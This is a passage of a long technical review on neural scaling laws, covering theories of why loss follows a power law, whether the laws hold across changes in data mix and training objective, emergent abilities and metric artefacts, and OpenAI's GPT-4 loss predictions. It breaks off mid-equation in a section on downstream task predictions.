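The data-manifold account explains the power law without assuming separate skills. In *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, Sharma and Kaplan (2020) treat a network as approximating a smooth function. They suppose that the network maps each context to a point in a space where nearby points call for similar predictions. These points could vary in thousands of directions but may lie close to a surface with far fewer dimensions, called a manifold. The number of dimensions, d, determines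 how much larger the network must be to capture finer detail.

We can model a network with N parameters as dividing the d-dimensional manifold into small cubes with sides of length s and using a linear approximation inside each. Covering the manifold takes about s^−d cubes, so if each cube uses a fixed number of parameters, s shrinks as N^(−1/d). The error of a linear approximation to a smooth function grows as s², and the excess cross-entropy grows as the square of a small error. The excess loss is therefore proportional to s⁴, which means it falls as N^(−4/d).

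Halving the side of the cubes takes twice as many parameters in one dimension and 1,024 times as many in ten. With many dimensions, even a modest gain in detail requires a far larger model, which would explain why scaling laws hold over such long ranges.

Sharma and Kaplan tested the formula by training small networks to imitate other networks whose number of inputs they controlled. Dividing 4 by the measured exponent gave almost exactly the dimension d that they measured separately from the distances between neighbouring points inside the trained network. The formula fit a GPT-type language model much less well. Kaplan's exponent of 0.076 implies about 53 dimensions, but the measured dimension was at least 90. The theory allows for this mismatch, because the exponent can be larger than 4/d when the function being learned is simpler than a generic one. For language models, therefore, the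 theory gives only a lower bound on the exponent.

The gap between the measured and implied dimensions is probably wider than it looks, because the theory concerns only the reducible part of the loss. The refitted Chinchilla exponent is a better guide to that part than Kaplan's, and it implies only about 11 or 12 dimensions. The two studies used different models and text, so the comparison is rough, but those differences can't easily explain a factor of about eight. Barkeshli and colleagues raise a more basic objection: sequences of discrete tokens have no obvious manifold at all. Sharma and Kaplan would presumably reply that the manifold lies in the network's internal representation of the text, where they measured it.

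Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, extended the argument to data. With more training examples, the typical distance from a new point to the nearest example shrinks as D^(−1/d), so the exponent for data should also be inversely proportional to d. They restricted this to what they call the resolution-limited regime, where either data or model size is scarce and the other is abundant. If the model is small and fixed while the data keeps growing, the gap between its loss and the lowest loss it can reach shrinks as 1/D for any dataset, because only sampling noise remains. On standard image datasets, the link between the data exponent and the measured dimension was less clear than in the artificial tests.

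In their image experiments, switching to another dataset or adding noise to the images changed the exponent strongly, but merging the categories that the network had to predict did not. This is only a hint that exponents depend more on the inputs than on the targets, because merging labels is a milder change than replacing next-token prediction with a reward.

### Learning the largest components first

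Bahri and colleagues also derived the power law for linear models, whose loss they could calculate exactly. A dataset's spectrum is the list of sizes, from largest to smallest, of the independent components that make up its variation. In images, for example, a few large components describe the broad layout and many small ones describe fine detail. Suppose the component of rank i has a size proportional to i^−(1+a). If a model captures the m largest components, its remaining loss is the sum of the rest, which is proportional to m^−a. This is the same sum as in the quantization model, with components in place of skills.

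In these linear models, loss falls with the same exponent, a, in both parameters and data, which is compatible with the nearly equal exponents in the Chinchilla refit. Bahri and colleagues argue that when the data lies on a smooth manifold, a is inversely proportional to the manifold's dimension. In that case, the spectral and manifold accounts describe the same thing.

A bolder conjecture is that ordinary deep networks also learn the components of a dataset's spectrum from largest to smallest, each at a speed proportional to its size. Learning the component of rank i then takes time proportional to i^(1+a), so one pass over D tokens is long enough to learn about D^(1/(1+a)) components. If the number of components a network can hold grows in proportion to N, the loss exponents are a for parameters and a/(1+a) for data. The quantization model predicts the same exponents, which are hard to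 reconcile with the refitted constants.

Bahri and colleagues demonstrated the linear theory on images of handwritten digits, which are very different from language. Linear theories also assume that a model's features stay fixed. Language models learn their features during training, including those for grammar and meaning, so it isn't clear how much of the theory applies to them.

### Clusters that produce both regimes

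The skill and manifold accounts could each be right for a different kind of data. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (Brill, 2024) derives both from percolation theory, a branch of physics about how random links join points into clusters.

Brill pictures every possible input as a point on a grid with many dimensions and links two neighbours if the same function gives the right answer for both. A linked cluster is a subtask that a network can learn as a unit. When few neighbours are linked, there are many separate clusters. Once the share of neighbouring pairs that are linked passes a critical threshold, one giant cluster dominates, and the network has to approximate a single large function, as in the manifold account. At the threshold itself, the cluster sizes follow a power law without anyone having to assume it in advance, so the clusters behave like Michaud's skills.

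Standard results in percolation theory give a = 1 for a grid of six or more dimensions. The quantization formulas then give exponents of 1 for model size and 0.5 for data. The predicted data exponent is higher than the refitted Chinchilla value, so Brill suggests that language models could still learn to use data somewhat more efficiently.

The prediction for model size is harder to test because it depends on a model's independent "degrees of freedom", and nobody knows how these relate to parameters. If the two are proportional, the predicted exponent is 1. If degrees of freedom grow with the width of the network instead, Brill estimates an exponent of 0.387 for Chinchilla's family of models, which is close to the fitted value. Since the theory allows both exponents, this match is only weak evidence for it. Brill's own experiments matched the predictions well, but they used a nearest-neighbour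 method on simulated clusters, with no neural network or text.

### An exponent measured from the text

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) predicted the data exponent of real, though small, language models in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*. In their theory, training on more text mainly lets a model use words further back in the text it is reading.

The explanation requires two measurements. The first is how quickly the correlation between two tokens weakens with the distance between them. In TinyStories, a set of simple stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the correlation falls as distance to the power −0.88. In a sample of D tokens, random noise of about D^(−1/2) hides any weaker correlation. The greatest distance at which a model can detect a correlation therefore grows as D^(1/(2 × 0.88)), so doubling that distance takes about 3.4 times as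 much text.

The second measurement is how much a longer context helps. In TinyStories, the uncertainty about the next token falls as context length to the power −0.325. Combining the two measurements gives a data exponent of 0.325/(2 × 0.88), or about 0.185. On WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, the same calculation gives 0.141.

Cagnetta and colleagues then trained transformers from scratch on increasing amounts of each text. The measured exponents agreed with the predictions within the error over most of the range on TinyStories and all of it on WikiText. The curves for individual context lengths look quite different from one another, but they collapsed onto roughly one curve when rescaled by the two measured exponents, which is a harder test than matching a single slope.

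This is the best evidence so far that the statistics of a text can determine its scaling exponent, but the useful context in these experiments was at most a few tens of tokens. Current models train on trillions of tokens and accept contexts of more than 100,000. The theory doesn't cover the exponent for parameters. It also relies on trained models to measure the uncertainty because counting every possible context is infeasible, but several architectures gave the same result. Because Cagnetta and colleagues fitted the uncertainty without an irreducible part, their exponents are more comparable to Kaplan's 0.095 than to the refitted 0.366.

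*From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (Dębowski, 2025) derives the scaling law, under explicit assumptions, from Zipf's law, the observation that a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank. Zipf's law implies that vocabulary grows as a power of text length (Heaps' law). This implies that the total uncertainty of a passage grows in a similar way (Hilberg's hypothesis), which in turn implies the scaling law. Cagnetta and colleagues also rely on a version of Hilberg's hypothesis, but they consider Dębowski's model of text highly stylized and doubt that it captures long-range links between words.

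### Power laws without power-law data

Barkeshli and colleagues argue that the power law in the loss need not come from a power law in the data. They trained two-layer transformers on random walks over a network of 8,192 points, each with about 13 neighbours. This is like a language in which the next word depends only on the current one, with about 13 equally likely options. Nothing in such data follows a power law, but the loss did, with average exponents of about 1.03 for parameters and 0.75 for data. A power law fitted the loss curves much better than an exponential did.

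This result is not so strange, because even a program that only counts which point follows which would have an excess loss that falls as 1/D. Its estimates become more accurate as it sees more examples. Such a task has a finite table of probabilities to learn, and language may not. Still, the experiment shows that a power-law curve is weak evidence for any theory that explains it. To be well supported, a theory has to predict the exponent, and of the theories described here, only Cagnetta's has matched an exponent measured on language models trained on text.

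Barkeshli and colleagues found that the data affects the exponents. They trained small transformers on real web text and on three simplified versions of it.

| Training text | Estimated irreducible loss | Parameter exponent | Data exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each token depends only on the previous one | 5.40 | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Written by a one-layer transformer | 4.04 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Written by a two-layer transformer | 3.81 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
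| Real web text | 3.18 | about 0.5 | about 0.5 |

The parameter exponent roughly halves as the text becomes more complex, though nearly all of the drop comes at the first step up in complexity. The data exponent barely changes.

Liu and colleagues (2025), whom Cagnetta and colleagues cite, disagree more sharply. They attribute power laws to superposition, in which a network represents more features than its internal representation has dimensions, so the features overlap. Superposition can produce a power law even when the features of the data have no power-law structure, which would make the law a property of the network.

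In most of the other accounts, the exponent depends on the data as much as on the network. The relevant property of the data is how fast skill frequencies fall, the dimension of the manifold, the spectrum, or the correlations between words, depending on the account. Brill's is a partial exception, since any high-dimensional dataset near the threshold should have the same exponents. As for the network, Cagnetta and colleagues expect shallow networks to scale worse on the same text. Barkeshli and colleagues found a parameter exponent of about 0.5 with one way of setting up the network's parameters and 0.35 with another, although the two sets of runs also differed in batch size and context length.

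Under these theories, adding mathematical proofs to a corpus of web pages may change the exponent as well as the level of the loss. In the quantization model, the exponent stays the same only if the frequencies of skills in the new mix fall off at the same rate as before. A new teaching signal could have a similar effect, because Sharma and Kaplan define the manifold by the features that matter for the training task. None of the theories implies that improvement would stop, and with a larger exponent, loss would fall faster with scale.

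## What is the argument that scaling laws hold only within one distribution?

If a scaling exponent depends partly on the text, a law fitted to one mix of text may be a poor guide to models trained on another. Several writers have raised parts of this worry. Put together, they make an argument about forecasting:

1. Researchers measured the scaling laws while keeping the text mix and the training objective fixed.
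2. Changing either one moves the curve by an amount that the law does not give.
3. The largest recent gains in ability came from such changes.

Therefore, extrapolating the law alone does not forecast those gains.

The conclusion is only that scaling laws should not be treated as forecasts of ability. Forethought, for example, introduces them as relationships that "govern how AI capabilities improve with more parameters, compute, or data". This shorthand is common, but Kaplan's and Hoffmann's groups fitted their laws to loss. The conclusion could be true even if the laws are accurate and progress continues or speeds up. The argument applies to future progress only if future gains come from the same sources as recent ones, which is an unstated assumption.

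A stronger version of the argument is that scale within one distribution never yields new kinds of ability. A toy case shows that someone can accept the argument about forecasting and still reject this stronger version.

### A toy case

Suppose mathematics makes up 0.1 percent of one corpus and 10 percent of another, and a model needs a billion tokens of mathematics to reach some level of skill. A developer sampling at random would have to train on a trillion tokens from the first corpus but only ten billion from the second. According to C = 6ND, training a model with one billion parameters would take 6 × 10²¹ operations on the first corpus and 6 × 10¹⁹ on the second.

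Suppose also that the reducible loss on mathematics is proportional to the number of mathematics tokens raised to the power −0.366, the data exponent in the refitted Chinchilla law. Training on ten times as much text from either corpus then multiplies that loss by 0.43, while switching from the first corpus to the second, with the same total number of tokens, multiplies it by 0.19. A forecaster who had fitted the law perfectly on the first corpus could predict the effect of more text but not of the switch, because the equation has no term for the share of mathematics in the corpus.

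The average loss would barely reflect an improvement in mathematics. In the first corpus, mathematics counts for 0.1 percent of the average, so cutting the loss on mathematics by a full unit lowers the average by only 0.001. The refitted difference in loss between Chinchilla and Gopher is 26 times as large.

Real corpora are messier than this toy case, because code and physics probably teach some mathematics too, and a corpus with more mathematics has less of something else. Even in the toy case, a model trained on the first corpus eventually learns the skill, but it takes a hundred times as much training. The argument about forecasting depends only on that difference in training.

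### What the experiments held fixed

Kaplan's and Hoffmann's main experiments measured the laws within one distribution, and this is the easiest part of the argument to check. A commenter on Nesov's LessWrong forum post *Slowdown After 2028* writes that the usual laws assume independent samples from a fixed distribution. Under that assumption, each new document is a random draw from the same pool, so later batches are, on average, as good as earlier ones.

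Developers don't collect text that way. Another participant in the thread supposes that AI companies used their best text first. If so, the next trillion tokens will be worse than the last, and the mix will change as the corpus grows even if nobody intends it to. The scaling laws would then cover neither ordinary growth nor deliberate changes such as adding proofs.

*The Scaling Laws Are In Our Stars Not Ourselves* (2025) traces the power law to the structure of the dataset, which is a reason to expect that a law measured on one distribution may not hold on another. The essay compares a larger model to a larger telescope and longer training to a longer exposure, both of which bring out finer detail in the same region of space. If we extend the comparison, a measurement of how fast detail appears in one region need not apply to another. The experiments on simplified text described earlier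 partly support this.

Researchers can also fit scaling laws that include the data mix or the training objective as a variable. If these laws predicted runs outside the range used to fit them, the argument would apply only to the standard laws, and forecasters could avoid the problem by using the expanded ones.

### How far a change moves the curve

The thread under *Slowdown After 2028* describes a simple case in which the token count is misleading. In a 2023 experiment, researchers kept the half of a corpus that most resembled Wikipedia and trained on it twice, which worked better than training once on the whole corpus. Both runs processed the same number of tokens, so the Chinchilla equation would predict the same loss for both. With a penalty for repetition, it would wrongly predict a higher loss for the run that repeated the filtered half.

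A single average can also hide changes that differ between kinds of text. Smith, Richardson, Dodge and their co-authors (2023) built Paloma, a benchmark that measures how well a model predicts text from 546 domains of English and code, including 100 Reddit communities. They built it because researchers commonly assume that perplexity on one distribution extrapolates to others. Kaplan's results on books and Wikipedia give that assumption some support, but only for models trained on one mix.

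Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured the effect of changing the data mix more directly. They took one public model recipe and one public corpus for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained small models on combinations of these recipes and corpora, using up to 10¹⁹ operations, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple choice. At the largest budget, six years of better corpora had the same effect as multiplying compute by 12.0, while six years of better recipes had the same effect as multiplying it by 3.7. A scaling law fitted to the 2019 corpus could not have predicted the gain from better corpora.

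It may still be possible to estimate such a figure with little compute. Patel and Han found that a statistical model in which corpus and recipe contribute independently explains 88 percent of the variation in scores, so a better corpus seems to help by a similar amount whichever recipe the developer uses. But they suspect that careful selection of text matters less for large models, which have capacity to spare for mediocre text. Chinchilla used nearly 60,000 times the compute of their largest runs, so the factor of 12 may not hold for models of that size.

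Researchers could settle this by training models on two data mixes over a wide range of compute budgets and comparing how much compute each mix needs to reach the same score. If the ratio between the two stays constant, small runs can measure it and so supply the quantity missing from the scaling law. If the ratio drifts, or the mix that is better at small scale is worse at large scale, the obstacle is serious. The same test would work for two training objectives, provided that both sets of models are scored on the same downstream tests.

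### Where recent gains came from

Arguments about whether scaling has stalled often conflate the law itself, the rate at which developers increase training compute, and the practical value of each tenfold increase. The law can hold exactly while developers increase compute more slowly. It can also hold while each tenfold increase becomes less useful, perhaps because developers have used up the available books and are adding forum comments. So evidence that recent gains came from new data or methods doesn't refute the law, but it is a reason not to base forecasts on the law alone.

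For example, Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that OpenAI probably used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model. A forecaster who ranked the two models by training compute would have put GPT-5 below GPT-4.5.

*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, a commentary on loss figures that OpenAI released in November 2026, extends the point to almost three years. It finds little difference in pre-training between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. It concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before answering. GPT-4.5, a larger model, was the exception. The commentary also notes that pre-training has been improving again since GPT-5.3, so this evidence supports the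 claim about recent gains up to GPT-5.2 but weakens it after that.

The timing of speedups is further evidence. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist looks at the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. The best score on the index began rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared. When nostalgebraist separated the companies, the speedup came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models sped up by a similar factor only in late 2025. Nostalgebraist suggests that both speedups were caused by large-scale reinforcement learning, which Anthropic adopted later.

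If that is right, the same change was followed by the same result twice, which is better evidence than a single break in a trend. But the data is sparse and noisy, and others attribute Anthropic's speedup to coding agents that help with its research.

The claim also depends on how far back "recent" goes. Multiplying Patel and Han's two factors gives a gain of about 44 times from better corpora and recipes over six years. Training a 1.5-billion-parameter model for Kaplan's default run takes about 1.2 × 10²¹ operations, and Chinchilla, two years later, used about 500 times as many. Growth in compute therefore probably contributed more up to 2022. Patel and Han add that better model designs may have helped mainly by preventing failures such as exploding gradients, which made such large runs possible. Comparisons at a small, fixed budget don't measure that benefit.

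A company could test the claim by combining old and new base models with old and new post-training. If the new post-training gave an old base model most of the improvement, the claim would be right. The improvement may require both the new base model and the new post-training, in which case it can't be cleanly divided between them. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, writes that GPT-4's skill at reasoning in steps motivated the work that led to reasoning models.

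### Replies from defenders of extrapolation

One reply is that prediction loss has kept tracking general ability despite the changes developers have made. Pachocki, who argues this, concedes that chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases ability without lowering perplexity. Jared Kaplan, first author of the 2020 scaling laws paper and now Anthropic's chief science officer, agrees in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training. He adds that loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning stage, where models learn to solve science problems and write code.

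Even if loss is an excellent measure of base models, it can be hard to forecast. Losses from successive products don't form a scaling law, because the developer may have changed the text, the design and the compute between them. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, report that OpenAI's loss on a fixed sample of its own code has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Extending the earlier trend would not have predicted this. Even on a fixed test set, loss on code can fall because a model trained on more code. Pachocki acknowledges a version of this problem, saying that GPT-2 and GPT-3's loss on code is a poor guide to their general ability because of what they were trained on.

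Another reply is that gains from data and methods follow their own trends, which a forecaster can also extrapolate. Microsoft AI (2026) reports "log-linear" gains over many thousands of steps of reinforcement learning, meaning that the score rises by roughly the same amount each time the number of steps doubles. According to nostalgebraist, progress on the Capabilities Index was roughly linear both before and after each company's speedup.

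This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the argument makes forecasting hopeless. But it also concedes that scaling laws hold only within one distribution, because the forecaster is now using information that the scaling law does not contain. The new trends also hold only under certain conditions. A curve from one reinforcement learning run describes one model and one set of tasks, and the index changed slope when a new method arrived. Patel and Han think the data trend could slow down, because developers can filter a fixed stock of text only so far and synthetic text may not extend it enough. They think it could also speed up, because testing a data mix is a routine experiment and automated researchers might find better mixes much faster.

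### From falling loss to new abilities

Even when the data mix stays the same, predicting a model's loss is different from predicting its abilities. *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* (Rushing and Gomez-Lavin, 2024) separates two hypotheses. The weak scaling hypothesis is that a model's error on held-out data falls as a power law in compute. The strong scaling hypothesis is that new cognitive abilities unexpectedly emerge as error falls.

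They argue that the weak hypothesis is falsifiable, since the curve could flatten, but not very interesting by itself, because people care about loss mainly for its supposed connection with ability. The hypothesis is almost too easy to falsify, because they put the exponent between 0.1 and 0.35, a range that excludes Kaplan's 0.050 for compute. The form of the law is more general than any particular exponent.

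They argue that the strong hypothesis is not falsifiable as it stands, because it doesn't specify which abilities will appear or when. If an expected ability fails to appear, defenders of the hypothesis can always say that the model was too small. Pachocki's forecast has this problem. He expects "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, but says he doesn't know what they will be.

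Rushing and Gomez-Lavin call the missing link between loss and ability the compression hypothesis. To predict text well, a model has to find compact regularities in it, and on this view the regularities amount to a simulation of whatever produced the text. Some experiments fit this idea. For example, a model trained on moves in the board game Othello develops an internal representation of the board that affects its choice of moves. But the hypothesis doesn't give the loss at which a particular ability should appear. Tests of ability are also open to doubt, because a test that measures reasoning in humans may measure something else in a language model.

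The stronger version of the argument is that scale within one distribution never yields new kinds of ability, which is the opposite of the strong scaling hypothesis. This version is easier to refute in principle, because one clear counterexample would refute it. In practice, its defenders can reply that the ability was not really new, or that the corpus already contained examples of it.

The sources for the forecasting argument provide little support for this stronger version. In the telescope picture, a larger model trained on the same text keeps resolving finer features. A commenter under *Slowdown After 2028* argues, in line with the quantization model, that once a model has mastered what appears once in a hundred billion tokens, it can go on to what appears once in a trillion. Some of those rarer things could be worked examples of a difficult skill. That leaves open the case of abilities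 with no examples in the corpus, which a model could acquire only by combining other abilities. To test this fairly, researchers would need to name such an ability, and the score that counts as having it, before anyone trains the larger model on the same data mix.

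## Can scale alone produce new abilities?

To test the claim that scale within one distribution never yields new abilities, researchers need small and large models trained on the same text with the same targets. Several published model families come close to meeting this condition.

### Learning from the prompt

GPT-3 is the usual example of scale producing a new ability, because OpenAI changed its training method little and still got a model that could learn tasks from its prompt. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, typically gave the model between 10 and 100 solved examples of a task, followed by an unsolved one. For translation, the prompt would list English phrases with their French equivalents and end with an English phrase without a translation. The model then predicted the next tokens as usual. This is called in-context learning. The model's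 parameters don't change, so what it learns from one prompt doesn't carry over to others.

Brown and colleagues describe GPT-3's training as similar to GPT-2's, but with a larger model, more varied data and a longer run. The objective was still next-token prediction. According to *A Survey of GPT-3 Family Large Language Models Including ChatGPT and GPT-4* (2023), GPT-2 trained on web pages, while GPT-3 also trained on Wikipedia and books. About 60 percent of GPT-3's training mix came from Common Crawl, a general crawl of the web, and 22 percent from WebText2, an expanded version of GPT-2's corpus. Comparing the two models therefore doesn't separate the effect of over a hundred times as many parameters from that of broader text.

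The GPT-3 family gives a cleaner comparison because its eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, were trained on the same text with the same targets. On a task that required removing stray symbols from a word, extra examples in the prompt helped the large models much more than the small ones. Across 42 benchmarks, average scores without examples rose steadily with size, and scores with examples rose faster. Because the models shared the same training text and targets, these differences come from scale.

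Whether in-context learning counts as a new ability is less clear. Brown and colleagues leave open whether the model learns a task from the prompt or recognizes one from its training text. The web contains many phrase lists and quizzes, so the model may have learned this skill from its corpus. But the smallest model was trained on the same corpus and benefited much less from examples in the prompt.

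### Thresholds in scale

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected dozens of cases in which an ability seemed to appear abruptly. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. On a plot of score against training compute, the score stays near random guessing until some scale, then rises well above it. The table gives the scale at which five of these abilities appeared.

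| Task | Model family | Parameters | Training compute (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting 3-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Adding and subtracting 4- and 5-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| MMLU (exam questions) | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| TruthfulQA (questions that invite common falsehoods) | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
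| Word in Context (does a word mean the same in two sentences?) | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

On Word in Context, the task in the last row, GPT-3 did no better than chance when its prompt held a single example. Brown and colleagues suspected that the model's architecture or next-token objective was the cause, and suggested training a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM kept the usual architecture and objective. Its 540-billion-parameter version scored above chance and well ahead of its 62-billion-parameter version, which had used about a tenth of the compute. More scale was enough to produce an ability that researchers had thought might require a new architecture or objective.

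The scale at which an ability appears also depends on the corpus and on how the model is built and trained. Wei and colleagues list 14 tasks on which the 62-billion-parameter PaLM scored above chance while two larger models, GPT-3 and the 137-billion-parameter LaMDA, did not. PaLM's training data had more code and multilingual text than LaMDA's, and the two models also differed somewhat in design. Nobody has separated the effects of these differences. Wei and colleagues also expect that some abilities may never appear, particularly on tasks very unlike anything in the training text.

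### All-or-nothing scores

Some of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, point out that an exact-match test gives no credit for a nearly correct answer. Suppose a correct answer has ten tokens and a model gets each token right with probability 0.8, independently of the others. It gets the whole answer right with probability 0.8¹⁰, or 11 percent. If the probability per token rises to 0.95, exact match rises to 60 percent, while the average number of correct tokens rises only from 8 to 9.5.

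The next table extends the example to six imaginary models, each with half the loss per token of the one before. If loss follows a power law with no irreducible part, a reasonable assumption for arithmetic, each halving requires multiplying model size by the same factor.

| Loss per token | Probability of each correct token | Average wrong tokens in ten | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.45 | 5.5 | 0.03% |
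| 0.4 | 0.67 | 3.3 | 1.8% |
| 0.2 | 0.82 | 1.8 | 14% |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 1.0 | 37% |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.5 | 61% |
| 0.025 | 0.98 | 0.2 | 78% |

On a test with 100 questions, the first model would almost certainly score zero and the second would get one or two right. A researcher who tested only these two models would see little sign of the ability, even though the loss was already falling as predicted.

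Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on four models from the GPT-3 family, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Exact-match accuracy rose sharply with model size. When they rescored the same answers by token edit distance (the number of tokens one must add, delete or replace to correct an answer), performance improved smoothly with size. When they generated many more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance on exact match.

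They also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks that supplied many of the reported cases. Over 92 percent of the emergent abilities identified there appeared under just two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice grade. The latter gives full credit if the right option has the highest probability and none otherwise. When they rescored LaMDA's multiple-choice answers with the Brier score, the squared error of the model's probabilities, the jumps disappeared. They also produced a jump on purpose in image models whose error fell smoothly, by counting only the images that a model reproduced to within a chosen error.

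The formula assumes that errors on different tokens are independent. Schaeffer and colleagues admit this is false, but the formula still reproduces the shape of the published curves. They also say that language models may still have emergent abilities. Their argument concerns how suddenly and unpredictably abilities appear, so it doesn't support the claim that scale never produces them. A model that adds correctly 61 percent of the time can do something that a model at 0.03 percent practically cannot, whether or not accuracy improved smoothly between them.

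### Thresholds that remain

Wei and colleagues anticipated part of this explanation. On six emergent BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answers improved even among small models whose scores were near chance, but the loss curves didn't indicate at what scale the scores would rise sharply. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) adds that people often care about the all-or-nothing score because it is closer to a model's usefulness. For example, a sum with one wrong digit is still wrong. The paper also suggests that researchers may pick a smooth metric after seeing the ability appear.

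*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) also traces the difficulty of predicting multiple-choice scores to the probability that a model puts on wrong options. Suppose a larger model raises the probability of the right option from 30 to 40 percent but also raises that of one wrong option from 25 to 45 percent. Its loss on the right answer is lower, but it now gets the question wrong. Predicting the score therefore requires predicting how the probabilities of all the options change.

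The most direct evidence comes from plotting ability against loss. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens, using the same English and Chinese corpus, tokenizer and architecture. They saved a copy of each model about every 43 billion tokens and tested the copies on 12 tasks. On every task, the three sizes fell on the same curve of score against loss, so a small model trained for a long time scored about the same as a large one trained briefly when their losses were equal.

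On eight tasks, such as reading comprehension and general-knowledge questions, scores improved from the start. On the other four, which were exam questions and math word problems, each in English and Chinese, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 and then climbed. Du and colleagues also trained 28 smaller models on at most 500 billion tokens each, and all of them stayed near chance on these four. Someone forecasting from only those 28 models would have found good trends for the first eight tasks but none for the other four.

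Du and colleagues checked whether the threshold came from the metric. For both sets of exam questions, they plotted the probability of the correct option, which is continuous, and it turned upward at about the same loss. The Brier score improved earlier, but only to 0.75, the score for giving each of four options a probability of one quarter. That improvement means the model has stopped being confidently wrong, which requires no knowledge of the subject. They did not repeat this check for the word problems, which they scored by exact match, so Schaeffer's explanation could still account for the threshold there.

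To use a loss threshold, a forecaster would need to know it in advance, but Du and colleagues found theirs only by training models past it. They also caution that larger models may not reveal further thresholds. The threshold's value doesn't transfer to another corpus or tokenizer, and even the shared curve may not hold when the training corpus changes. Du and colleagues cite work by Shin and colleagues in which lower perplexity did not always bring better in-context learning across different corpora.

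Chance in training can also decide whether a model acquires an ability. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models that were trained to add and differed only in their random seed, which fixes the arbitrary choices in a training run. The models were tested on sums of lengths that the training had not covered. Their exact-match scores fell into two separate groups, and so did their scores on a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token of the answer. If this also happens in large language models, a forecast for a single expensive run may have to be a probability of success.

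*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reviews the debate and concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported cases but not all, since researchers have also found sharp transitions in continuous metrics and inside models during training. A natural explanation for such transitions is the quantization model, in which a network cannot do a task that needs several skills until it has learned them all.

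The stronger argument therefore fails as a general claim. In both GPT-3's arithmetic and Du's exam results, larger or longer-trained models did things that weaker models could not, with the text mix and the teaching signal fixed. These results don't settle whether scale can produce abilities that have no examples in the corpus.

### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

If abilities do come with scale, a developer would like to know which ones before paying for the training run. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the best-known attempt. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI predicted its final loss on the company's own code, which was not in the training set. It fitted the equation

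L = a × C^b + c

to smaller models trained by the same method with up to 10,000 times less compute. Here C is training compute, b is negative, and c is the irreducible loss. The curve predicted the final loss closely, although OpenAI gives no numerical error. The shared method made this a favourable case for a scaling law.

OpenAI also predicted results on HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, from models with up to 1,000 times less compute. It extrapolated the logarithm of the pass rate, the share of attempts that solve a problem. This helps because the logarithm of an all-or-nothing score is proportional to the loss. In the table of imaginary models, exact match jumps from almost nothing to most of the answers, but its negative logarithm halves at each step, from 8 to 0.25. OpenAI found that the negative logarithm of the pass rate, averaged over problems, followed an approximate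 power law in compute.

*Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023) introduced PassUntil, a method that keeps sampling a model's answers until one passes. It works only if small models succeed at least occasionally. At a pass rate of 0.03 percent, a model needs about 3,000 attempts, on average, for one success. The method's HumanEval prediction was less accurate for one series of models than for another, and improved when the method treated each problem separately.

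OpenAI left out the 15 hardest HumanEval problems and sorted the others into six groups by difficulty. Its predictions of GPT-4's performance were very accurate for the third-easiest group and almost as good for most of the others. The main exception was the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted. Leaving out the hardest problems matters more than that error, because a new ability would show on those problems.

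Some trends even change direction. Hindsight Neglect tests whether a model can judge a bet by its odds rather than its outcome. Among earlier models, larger ones did worse on it, so extrapolating from them would have predicted a further decline, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

GPT-4's other results are weaker evidence about the effect of scale alone, because OpenAI did not disclose the model's size, compute or data. GPT-4 scored 92 percent on GSM8K, the English word problems that Du's group also used, but OpenAI had included part of that benchmark's training set in the pre-training data. On multiple-choice exams, the base model did as well on average as the version with further training on human feedback. This suggests that those abilities came from pre-training, but not how much of the gain came from more compute and how much from better text.

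### How often task scores follow loss

OpenAI's success concerned one benchmark with the hardest problems removed. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, asked how often such predictions could work in general. They went back to the 46 tasks in the study by Gadre and colleagues, whose heavily overtrained models appeared earlier, and looked for a regular relation such as

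y = a × e^(cx) + b

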